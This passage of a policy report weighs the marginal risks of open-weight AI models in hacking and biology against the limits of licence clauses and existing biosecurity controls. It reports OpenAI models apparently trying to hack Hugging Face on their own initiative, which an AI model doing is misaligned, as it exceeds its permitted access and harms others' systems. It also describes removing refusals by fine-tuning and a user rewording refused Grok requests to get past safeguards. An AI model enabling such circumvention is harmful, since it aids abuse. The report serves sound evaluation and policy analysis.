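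Someone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it to remove its refusals to help with dangerous requests, and the developer cannot see this happen. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 evaluation by the British government's AI Security Institute, lists what a developer permanently loses by releasing weights: the ability to monitor use, ban users, improve the safeguards on existing copies or withdraw the model.

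The misuses in the biological columns require a laboratory, while much of what is in the last column does not. Someone who wants to break into a company's network already has the necessary equipment, a computer. Someone who wants to make a pathogen still has to obtain materials and get living cells to behave as intended, whatever information the model provides. The evidence on misuse therefore differs greatly between hacking and biology.

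### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. A simple formula multiplies three quantities:

marginal risk = people who try × change in their chance of success × harm if they succeed

The numbers in the next table are all invented. They show how the formula behaves and are not estimates of any real danger.

| Release | People who try each year | Change in chance of success | Harm per success | Added harm per year |
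|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common plasmid | 50 | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | $50 |
| Hazardous sequence, not published before | 50 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $100 billion | $5 million |
| Frontier model, used for hacking | 10,000 | 1 in 50 | $100,000 | $20 million |
| Frontier model, used for biology | 50 | 1 in 100,000 | $100 billion | $50 million |

The plasmid is safe to share because even a successful misuser could do almost nothing with it. The hazardous sequence may be worth restricting, even though hardly anyone would succeed in misusing it, because a success would be so destructive. The model requires a separate estimate for each kind of harm, and the two estimates add up to $70 million a year.

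Most of that total comes from a one-in-100,000 chance that nobody could measure, since an experiment would need far more than 100,000 participants to detect it. If the chance were zero, the model's total would fall to $20 million. If it were one in 10,000, the total would be $520 million. People who disagree about open weights often accept the same formula but assume different values for this chance.

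The formula also assumes that a release does not change how many people try or how much harm a success does. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which estimates how smaller wars affect the risk of catastrophic terrorism, lets attempts, success and severity all vary. Attempts can rise fast once a method spreads. Mexican cartels carried out five drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022. That increase came from the spread of human skill, with no help from AI. The fuller formula multiplies the three quantities after the release and subtracts their product before it.

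### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Developers had usually judged the danger of an open release by how often the model refused harmful requests, which reveals little about a model that strangers can retrain. OpenAI's researchers instead tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could before releasing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. The researchers assumed an attacker who had expert staff, specialised data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not build such a model from scratch.

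OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions the company wanted to answer. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to OpenAI's "High" capability threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. The second concerned marginal risk, and was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

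For biology, the team removed the model's refusals and trained it further on biology problems and web searching. It then compared the altered model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of four in-house tests and did worse on the other three. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On four outside tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points above DeepSeek's R1 with web access. On most of the in-house tests, some other open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss as released.

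For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, but it barely improved. Removing refusals made no difference because the original model had never refused these tasks. It failed for reasons such as managing its time badly, misusing its tools and abandoning approaches that were working. In five simulated computer networks, every model tested, including o3, failed every time unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching published code in private might be able to make that many attempts, but so many failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

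OpenAI concluded that the release added little risk. Its team did not retrain the rival open models and so underestimated what an attacker could already do with them, which strengthens the conclusion. Other flaws in the comparison weaken it, because the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and most of the tests used harmless questions as substitutes for dangerous work. OpenAI was also judging its own product. METR (2025), an outside evaluation group, reviewed the methods but did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

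Wallace and colleagues warn that if each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can pass the marginal test while the total danger climbs. In the invented example above, ten releases that each added one in 100,000 to the chance of a biological attack would together add one in 10,000, or $500 million a year. They therefore recommend looking at absolute risk as well.

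### The stronger open models of 2026

Government institutes have since tested much more capable open models, mostly for hacking ability. UK AISI gave two of them 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier. UK AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025.

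UK AISI also uses a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker who has already gained a foothold must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse, but a full run with it cost $1.19 at advertised prices, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and about $85 for the closed models.

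The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result for GLM-5.2 in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model solved 39% of a set of difficult hacking puzzles, against 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It refused most openly malicious requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that asked for a working attack on a browser component without stating a bad purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct, so the result shows weaker refusals but does not prove that the answers are dangerous.

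UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 steps of The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven of ten. On a separate test with 41 known browser flaws, Kimi K3 never took full control of the program, while the best closed models did so about 20 times on average.

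The simulated network has no defenders and contains a deliberate route for the attacker. Even so, the institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended companies by itself if someone gave it initial access. The previous August, OpenAI had found that no model could get through a simulated network without hints. Less than a year later, that was no longer true of open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo, the current leaders, came out after these tests.

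The non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models in both cybersecurity and biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks, whereas Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the cybersecurity test on it. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular ran the model on its own servers and found it strongest on short technical problems, including three that required several linked steps and a change of plan when the first approach failed.

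CAISI's estimate is longer. It put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the US frontier across all its subjects, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports. Even with that lag, defenders have less than a year between when an ability first appears in a closed model and when anyone can download weights that have it.

On 14 August 2026 the developer Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai evaluated the model with selected security partners, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes, and then released the weights under the MIT licence. Two weeks is long enough to repair some serious flaws in widely used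 software, but much too short for hospitals, councils and small companies to install all the repairs.

### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

Written tests are a poor guide to whether someone could carry out biological work. Companies rely on them because they are cheap to run and easy to compare. Epoch AI reviewed the companies' published reports and found that automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

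In a 2026 study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, novices were about four times as accurate on written biology problems when they could use language models, and they beat experts on three of four tests. Growing healthy cells depends more on tacit skill than these problems do. People learn such skill by doing or watching and find it hard to put into words.

The largest test of practical work took place in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate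 the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the work, leading at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

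Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Far fewer people finished than they had expected, so the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The results make a very large effect unlikely but don't rule out a smaller one that would still matter.

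The participants' experience helps explain the small effect. The models often supplied wrong DNA sequences, and novices could not tell that they were wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, presumably because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. An earlier trial by Romero-Severson and colleagues, with only ten participants, also found no significant difference.

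These results are reassuring about beginners using mid-2025 models, but less so about other users or newer models. By CAISI's measure, GLM-5.2 is about as capable as GPT-5.2, a closed model that came out months after the trial ended, so anyone can now download a model at least as good as those the participants used. Trained biologists may also gain more than beginners, since they can spot wrong answers and ask better questions. When Anthropic tested 33 biologists with doctorates in 2026, those with AI wrote plans for a biological catastrophe that scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. Graders judged none of the plans fully workable, and no published trial has yet measured how much AI helps experts in a real laboratory.

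Automation may reduce the need for practical laboratory skill. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, researchers ran an AI-written script that assembled DNA correctly in all three attempts. SecureBio cautions that the task is a narrow part of what an attacker would have to do, and that the result does not prove AI has made biological weapons easier to build.

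### Documented misuse of open weights

The best-documented harm from open weights is AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery. In October 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against such material, reported that users of a single dark-web forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in one month. Its analysts assessed about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal. Offenders mainly used Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that they could adapt and run at home without any company seeing their requests.

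Evidence about language models is thinner. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malware that used Alibaba's open Qwen model to generate commands for infected computers. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group that works for Russian military intelligence. The malware reached Qwen through Hugging Face's online service, which could have cut off the attackers' access. The next month, the security firm ESET announced that it had found ransomware that used gpt-oss-20b. The ransomware turned out to be a prototype built by researchers at New York University.

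*Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram has made AI part of its combat and daily operations. The group could do much of this with an ordinary chatbot, so its use of AI is not in itself evidence against open weights. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, argues that policy has not kept up with the spread of open models among malicious groups.

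No public case appears to connect open weights with a biological attack. This is somewhat reassuring, but less so than a similar record would be for closed models, because a company that hosts a model can search its logs for misuse and report what it finds. When people run a downloaded model in private, investigators usually learn of it only if they seize a computer or the attackers leave traces of the model.

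### The sceptics' case

Many terrorism researchers doubt that AI changes much. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, argues that most of the feared attacks remain hypothetical and terrorists have historically preferred tools that are cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts an effect that is "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the main uses. On this view, a bomber who can find instructions in a library gains little from a chatbot that repeats them.

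History supports the sceptics on sophisticated weapons. But open models increasingly have the qualities that terrorists are thought to prefer. They are easy to get and adapt, and can now attempt a simulated break-in for little more than a dollar. The main quality they still lack is reliability, as Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts shows, but that is improving quickly. Unlike a library, a model can also answer a follow-up question or work out why an experiment failed. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues, observes that leading developers and government institutes now regard a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern.

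The sceptics' argument about tacit skill is stronger. The Massachusetts trial suggests that practical difficulty stopped most beginners with or without AI, and a real attacker would also have to find materials and set up a laboratory, both of which the trial provided. However, this argument applies only to biological harm. Hacking also requires tacit skills, but a model can practise them directly on a computer.

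Another objection is that if determined people can get dangerous help from a closed model, an open one of similar ability adds less to what they can do. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude, a closed model, to attack about 30 organisations. In September 2026 the company blocked scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

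The same cases also show that a supplier can notice misuse and end it, as Anthropic did, though not always before harm occurred. A supplier can also repair its safeguards. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version of that closed OpenAI model rarely refused requests for help in getting round the checks on DNA orders when its outer filters were switched off. SecureBio told OpenAI, and the updated version refused every such request. If OpenAI had found the problem after publishing the weights, it could have released a corrected model, but users could have kept the old one.

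The best security argument for open weights is that defenders need them. The Decoder reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models tried to hack into Hugging Face on their own initiative, and the site's staff used open-weight models to help fend them off. A closed model may be less dependable in such an emergency. The refusals that stopped SaferAI from finishing its test could also stop a company from testing its own network. UK AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research, even though it warns about the irreversible risk of release.

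In the formula, defensive use lowers an attacker's chance of success, and a large enough reduction could mean that a release makes people safer overall. This is most likely where a few skilled teams protect everyone, as when a major browser's engineers fix a flaw and send the update to all its users. It is less likely for a small hospital that runs old software and has nobody to operate an AI model. No evaluation has measured the help to attackers and the help to defenders together. For the strongest open models, tests from 2026 make it hard to dismiss some added risk from hacking, whereas in biology the size of any added risk is still largely a guess.

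### Biological design models

The two sides of this comparison overlap in biological design models, whose weights generate genetic sequences. Developers train these models on DNA or proteins instead of ordinary text. A user can, for example, ask for a protein of a certain shape and send the resulting sequence to a synthesis company. The Arc Institute, a Californian non-profit, released the weights of one such model, Evo 2, in February 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, less than a twentieth as many as Ergo, so it needs far less hardware.

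Later that year, researchers at Arc and Stanford used models from the Evo family to design complete genomes for a virus that infects only bacteria. Of about 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses. Viruses of this kind could help doctors treat infections that resist antibiotics. The experiment also showed that a model could design a functioning genome, which is far more complex than the single-function parts in a BioBrick collection.

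The biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink argued in 2023 that language models and design models create different risks. A language model could help more people reach an existing level of capability, which raises the first two numbers in the formula. A design model is of little use to a beginner but could let an expert make something worse than what is found in nature, which raises the third. Sceptics reply that very dangerous pathogens already exist in nature, so an expert who wanted to cause a disaster would not need a new design. That is probably true of most attackers, but it is less convincing for a state or a well-funded group that wants an agent with particular properties.

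Some developers have tried to limit the danger by leaving sequences from certain viruses out of the training data, as Arc did with viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Wei et al. (2025) built a set of tests called BioRiskEval to check whether this precaution survives fine-tuning, and found that fine-tuning could restore some of the missing knowledge. Other developers keep their weights private. NTI (2026), a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that a growing number of companies offer design services through websites, so customers can use a model without holding its weights or data. It adds that limited access makes it harder for outsiders to learn what the restricted models can do.

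Design models are narrower than language models, so they are easier to sort by risk. A developer could publish a model that designs industrial enzymes and restrict one trained on human viruses, much as a repository can send out a fluorescent protein freely and control access to a pathogen. The sorting would be less reliable than it is for genetic parts because a user can retrain the enzyme model on other data, though they would need the data, the expertise and eventually a laboratory.

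## Licence clauses that forbid harmful use

The user contract of the BioBrick Public Agreement (BPA) has one sentence on misuse, which requires users to refrain from "intentionally harmful, negligent, or unsafe uses" of the parts. Another clause requires them to obey the laws that apply to the material, including safety and export control laws.

The BioBricks Foundation did not define any of these words. A company that engineers bacteria to kill crop pests intends to harm the pests, and a student who spills a harmless culture may have been negligent. The contract has no clause on ending a user's rights or paying damages for misuse, and it makes nobody responsible for checking compliance. A contributor could presumably sue for breach of contract, but would have to find out about the misuse and show a loss from it.

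By contrast, the Open Source Seed Initiative (OSSI) pledge lets people use seed "in any way you choose" and forbids them to restrict other people's use "by patents or other means". A breeder who added a ban on harmful uses to a pledged variety would break the pledge. OSSI instead controls which varieties enter its collection. It refuses GM varieties and requires anyone who pledges a hemp variety to send laboratory results showing that the plants contain no more than 0.3% THC, the compound that makes cannabis intoxicating. Checking at entry works well for seed because a variety has few uses, and examining the plant reveals most of them.

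### RAIL licences and model use policies

A model has too many uses for its developer to judge them all by inspecting it, so some developers began to list forbidden uses in the licence. Danish Contractor and colleagues set out the idea in a 2022 paper on Responsible AI Licences (RAIL). Developers applied it that year to two prominent models, the image generator Stable Diffusion and BLOOM, a language model built by an international group of researchers.

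Stable Diffusion's OpenRAIL licence lets anyone use, change or sell the model, except for purposes prohibited in an attached list. Anyone who passes on the model or a derivative must impose the same prohibitions on the next user. This resembles share-alike, except that only the prohibitions must be passed on, so a company can fine-tune Stable Diffusion and keep its version secret if its customers accept the list. The developer also reserves the right to restrict misuse remotely, but cannot do so once the model runs on somebody else's computer.

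Meta's licence for Llama 2, released in July 2023, includes an acceptable use policy. Meta can terminate the licence of anyone who breaks the policy and require them to delete the model. Henderson and Lemley compared the policy with those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that they share many prohibitions, including bans on promoting violence, invading privacy, impersonating people and giving unsupervised professional advice.

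Users learn far more from lists like these than from the BPA's one sentence, but the lists also forbid some useful things. OpenRAIL forbids providing medical advice or interpreting medical results, so a nurse in a remote clinic who used such a model to explain a patient's blood test would break the licence even if the answer was right. Developers do not seem to take every item seriously. Henderson and Lemley found that models readily answered medical, financial and legal questions although their makers' terms forbade using them for professional advice.

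### The quarrel over the words "open source"

A licence that lists forbidden uses breaks the Open Source Initiative's (OSI) rule against excluding fields of endeavour. Programmers were arguing about this rule before language models were widely known. Around 2019, several wrote "ethical" software licences, including one that barred uses that violate human rights. Dirk Riehle, a German professor who studies open source, objected to calling these licences open source.

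The software lawyer Kyle Mitchell replied to Riehle on behalf of the programmers. In *This Mess We're In*, he points out that the GNU General Public License, the share-alike licence used for Linux, also grew out of an ethical conviction. The licence discriminates against companies that sell closed software, yet the OSI has always accepted it. Mitchell concludes that the definition owes more to politics and marketing than to rigour.

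He is right about the history, but the two kinds of condition differ in practice. A closed software company can satisfy the Linux licence by publishing its code, whatever business it is in, but an arms manufacturer can comply with a ban on weapons work only by not using the program. Somebody also has to decide what counts as weapons work. A commercial product may contain hundreds of open source components, and if each had its own list of forbidden uses, the seller would have to check every customer against all of them.

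In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) accept that use restrictions are incompatible with open source licences, and conclude that models need different licences. They propose a revised Apache 2.0 with a use policy attached as an exhibit. This would remove the contradiction between a licence that permits every use and a policy that forbids some. The revised licence would probably still bind only the people who accepted it.

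### Which open-weight models still have use clauses

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 106 of them (21.2%) came with a use policy. For 89 of these, the policy was part of a custom licence. The other 17 were Google's Gemma models, which had a separate policy. Permissive licences covered 61.4% of the 500.

Google has since dropped its custom licence. Slashdot's *Google Announces Gemma 4 Open AI Models, Switches To Apache 2.0 License* quotes a report that Google acknowledged developers' frustration with AI licensing. Other large developers have also moved away from custom licences, although IntuitionLabs notes that Llama 4 keeps its use policy.

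| Model family | Earlier terms on harmful use | Terms of a more recent model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | Use policy built into the licence | The same, for Llama 4 | IntuitionLabs |
| Gemma (Google) | Google's own licence and a prohibited use policy | Apache 2.0, for Gemma 4 | Slashdot |
| DeepSeek | List of use restrictions attached to its own licence | MIT, for V4-Pro | Chae and colleagues; 虎嗅网 |
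| Nemotron (Nvidia) | Licence that ended if a user disabled safety guardrails without a suitable replacement | OpenMDW 1.1, for some models | IntuitionLabs |

Nvidia's old condition was unusual because it named an action, disabling a guardrail, instead of a purpose. A court could establish whether someone had done this more easily than whether they had meant harm. But Nvidia would still have had to find out, and a user could disable a guardrail in private.

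Nearly a fifth of the models that Chae and colleagues examined belonged to Alibaba's Qwen family, mostly released under Apache 2.0. A usage policy on Alibaba's website forbids various harmful uses, but the model pages do not mention it. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without requiring users to accept any terms, so Alibaba would struggle to show that a user had agreed to the usage policy. When OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 in 2025, it included a less restrictive usage policy, which is a few lines long and mainly requires users to obey the law, much as the BPA does.

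A use policy can also serve purposes other than safety. Llama 4's policy restricts some users by location, which has little to do with whether they mean harm. According to IntuitionLabs, it withholds the licence for Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the European Union. They can still use products that other firms build on the models.

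*State of the Source at ATO 2025*, from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), found that custom licences are becoming more popular and that many of them restrict use. But half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have an OSI-approved licence, according to the OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, and such a licence cannot exclude a field of use. Developers have a fairly clear commercial reason to leave out use clauses, which drive away some customers because their lawyers have to study them, and which bring little benefit if the developer never enforces them.

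### The enforcement record

By 2025, no developer had sued over its licence terms. Henderson and Lemley doubted that cost was the main reason, since some of these companies are among the largest in the world. For example, users had adapted Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people without their consent, which its licence terms forbid, but no developer took them to court. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that offered such images, but under California's unfair competition law rather than a model licence.

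In July 2026 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued a South Carolina man, alleging that he had broken its terms of service by using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* reports that the company is seeking damages and an order permanently barring him from its platform. According to the complaint, he opened several accounts under false identities and kept rewording requests that Grok refused. Police had already arrested him on charges of sexually exploiting minors.

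Because Grok runs as an online service, xAI could see the accounts and requests, and could act without going to court. xAI says it has suspended more than 52,000 accounts and sent more than 73,000 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, leading to nearly 250 arrests in 2026. In January 2024, OpenAI similarly banned a developer who had used its model to imitate the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. A company that publishes weights has no such accounts to close, and none appears to have sued anyone for misusing a downloaded model.

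Meta came closest to enforcing a licence clause against harmful use when it sent copyright notices over the leaked LLaMA model, though these concerned copying more than misuse. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta gave up on them as copies of the model multiplied and recipients began to contest the notices.

The best-known breach of a model use policy concerned the Chinese military. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper published that June by Chinese researchers, some of them from the Academy of Military Science, the People's Liberation Army's main research body. They had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to create ChatBIT, which they intended to help gather intelligence and make operational decisions. Meta's policy prohibited military use, and a company executive told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised.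 Meta could do little else, because the researchers already had the weights and worked beyond the practical reach of an American court.

The episode is better evidence about the clause than about how much Llama helped the army, since the model was small and already out of date. The researchers evidently did not fear the consequences of the breach, because they named Llama in their own paper, which is how outsiders learned of it. A few days after the Reuters report, Meta announced an exception to the same policy that would let US defence agencies and their contractors use Llama for national security work.

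### Whom a clause restrains

Critics argue that use restrictions bind only people who obey the law. For serious crimes, this is almost entirely true. Someone who plans to release a pathogen already risks life in prison, so the threat of losing a model licence adds no further deterrent.

A clause that forbids harmful use can change behaviour only among people who would otherwise do what it forbids but who will obey a licence. This group includes hardly any terrorists and consists mostly of companies considering lawful but contested uses, such as surveillance, and people too cautious to risk a dispute. Douglas Crockford, who wrote the JSON licence's ban on evil uses, liked to tell audiences that IBM's lawyers had asked him for an exemption, which he granted to IBM and its "minions".

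The clauses work best on lawful uses, so it matters who writes them. Chae and colleagues note the objection that private companies set these norms unilaterally and that the rules differ between companies. Meta's decision to exempt one country's armed forces supports this objection, even if the decision was right, because a legislature would have had to debate it first.

Some of the people who obey these clauses are trying to prevent harm. A broad ban on producing malicious code could stop a hospital's security team from using a model to test its own network's defences, while a criminal gang would ignore the ban. Henderson and Lemley give examples of closed developers whose terms discouraged research. In 2023, the image company Midjourney told users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You". It removed the sentence after complaints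 from researchers who were testing whether image models reproduced copyrighted work. In the formula for marginal risk, a clause that slows defenders more than attackers makes a release slightly more dangerous.

Even people who would obey a clause restricting use often never see it. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from datasets through models to applications. When a model had a licence written for AI, such as OpenRAIL or Llama's, only 4.2% of the steps from model to application kept that type of licence. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has a licence that restricts use. Of the 321 applications built on it that declared any licence, 314 had dropped StarCoder's licence label.

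These figures overstate the number of breaches. Many applications only call a model and contain none of it, so an MIT label on the application's own code may be legally correct. Jewitt and colleagues also tracked only licence labels, not the full terms. But a programmer who builds on one of those 314 applications will see no sign that StarCoder's licence forbids any uses.

### Hosting sites, companies and liability

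A use clause may have some effect even without a lawsuit. Chae and colleagues suggest that hosting sites could remove or restrict models that people repeatedly misuse, and that users could report violations. A written rule gives the site a reason it can quote to the uploader. Commercial hosts also pass the rules on to their customers. Databricks, which sells access to many companies' models, lists Llama 4's acceptable use policy beside the model.

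But hosting sites can do this without the developer's clause. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had fine-tuned on posts from an internet forum notorious for abuse. The base model was under Apache 2.0, which forbids no uses, and Hugging Face made the decision itself. People who had already downloaded GPT-4chan could keep using it.

Companies that take legal advice are the most likely to comply with these clauses. The law firm Cooley tells clients to check that a model's licence permits their intended use before they deploy it, and to check for added duties if they plan to fine-tune the model or build a product on it. A bank that follows this advice will probably drop a project that the licence clearly forbids. This effect is limited to organisations that were unlikely to cause deliberate harm anyway, but it may reduce careless uses, such as letting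 a model give medical advice with no doctor involved.

Developers may value these clauses most because they help protect them from blame. The BPA makes users assume all the risk of using a part, and its ban on harmful use supports the contributor's position if something goes wrong. AI developers have similar reasons for using such clauses. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, 2026) looked for references to the European Union's AI Act on Hugging Face and found few. Those on model pages mostly claimed compliance or made downstream users responsible for it. Compliance statements in general dealt more with who was responsible than with how to comply.

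xAI's lawsuit can serve the same purpose. The company is itself a defendant in several cases about images that Grok produced, and The Next Web observes that suing a user shifts attention from the system to the person who typed the request. There are limits to this. A use policy is a contract between the developer and the user, and the person in the image never signed it, so it cannot by itself take away that person's right to sue the developer. A court might treat the policy as evidence that the developer took some care, but would presumably also ask what the developer did to prevent foreseeable misuse.

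*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), which draws on interviews, warns that untested RAIL licences create a "false sense of security", because developers may assume users are following the rules. Policymakers can make the same mistake. When the US government asked in 2024 about the risks of open models, Meta cited Llama 2's use policy among its precautions. The agency in charge then listed government review of model licences as one possible policy. Henderson and Lemley advise officials not to rely on such terms until a court has tested them.

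### Why one sentence was enough for genetic parts

The BPA's sentence is vaguer than any RAIL list and no easier to enforce. This did not matter much, because most shared parts are of little use to a criminal, and biosafety rules, export controls and the checks that many synthesis companies make on orders apply whether or not a user has read the contract. The BPA's clause on obeying the law refers users to some of these controls, so the ban on harmful use mainly restates duties they already have.

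A clause forbidding harmful use would have to prevent far more harm for model weights than for plasmids. In the invented figures used earlier to illustrate marginal risk, the common plasmid added $50 of expected harm a year, so that is all that would result if its clause failed completely. The frontier model added $70 million. If a use policy stopped one attempt in twenty, $66.5 million would remain, and even that is optimistic, because the people a licence deters are probably the least dangerous. Better drafting would do little to reduce the remaining harm, because most of it comes from people who will not read the licence.

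A developer can do more to prevent harmful use before it publishes the weights than it can afterwards through a licence clause. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has no list of forbidden uses, but the company has published a framework that sets conditions for future releases and restricts when it will open the weights, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). OSSI's hemp test also applies before anyone else has the material.

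## Laws, checkpoints and recall outside the licence

The OpenMTA, the standard agreement for passing on biological samples, requires recipients to "ensure compliance with all applicable laws, rules, and regulations." Kahl and colleagues kept this clause general because the laws that apply to a sample differ between countries and change over time. They advise against using the OpenMTA for material under strict biosecurity rules. They were able to write such a permissive agreement because governments already controlled the dangerous samples by other means.

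### Controls on pathogens, laboratories and GM crops

A US laboratory must register with the government before it holds anything on the federal list of select agents, which includes the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. The FBI vets the people who will have access. The government must also approve each transfer between laboratories, and anyone who knowingly supplies an unregistered person can go to prison for five years. The list also covers genetic material that could produce an infectious copy of a listed virus, so a laboratory cannot avoid the rules by sending the genome instead. British laboratories must notify the Home Office if they hold material on a similar list. The EU controls exports of listed pathogens and leaves most rules on laboratory security to its member states.

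Biosafety rules govern how people work with organisms once they have them. They sort experiments by risk into four levels of containment, from an ordinary bench to a sealed laboratory where staff wear air-supplied suits. In Britain and the EU, the rules apply to every laboratory that genetically modifies microorganisms. The main US guidelines bind only institutions that take federal money for such research. The White House issued a stricter policy on high-risk research in July 2026. In Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, says that some categories of research are too risky to pursue.

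GM crops need approval before farmers can grow them commercially. In the United States, the Department of Agriculture considers whether the plant could become a pest, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews crops that make their own insecticide, and the Food and Drug Administration consults developers about food safety. The EU requires a scientific assessment and a vote by member states, and its approvals last ten years. In November 2025, England opened an easier route for plants whose genetic changes could have arisen through ordinary breeding, but a soybean with a bacterial gene still needs full approval there.

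Regulators approve an "event", meaning the insertion of particular DNA at one place in the plant's genome. Varieties that breeders develop by crossing the event into other plants generally share its approval. The University of Arkansas could therefore release its generic soybean without repeating the safety studies that Monsanto had paid for.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

These controls have a gap, because someone who cannot get a sample of a virus might order its genome in pieces. Scientists showed in 2002 that they could build poliovirus chemically. By the middle of that decade, private groups had developed screening software for synthesis companies, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). The software compares each order with known sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match,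 the company asks who the customer is and why they want the DNA.

DNA screening was voluntary in the United States until the White House issued a new policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how the policy will work when it takes full effect in October 2027.

1. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains the list of worrying sequences and tests screening software against it.
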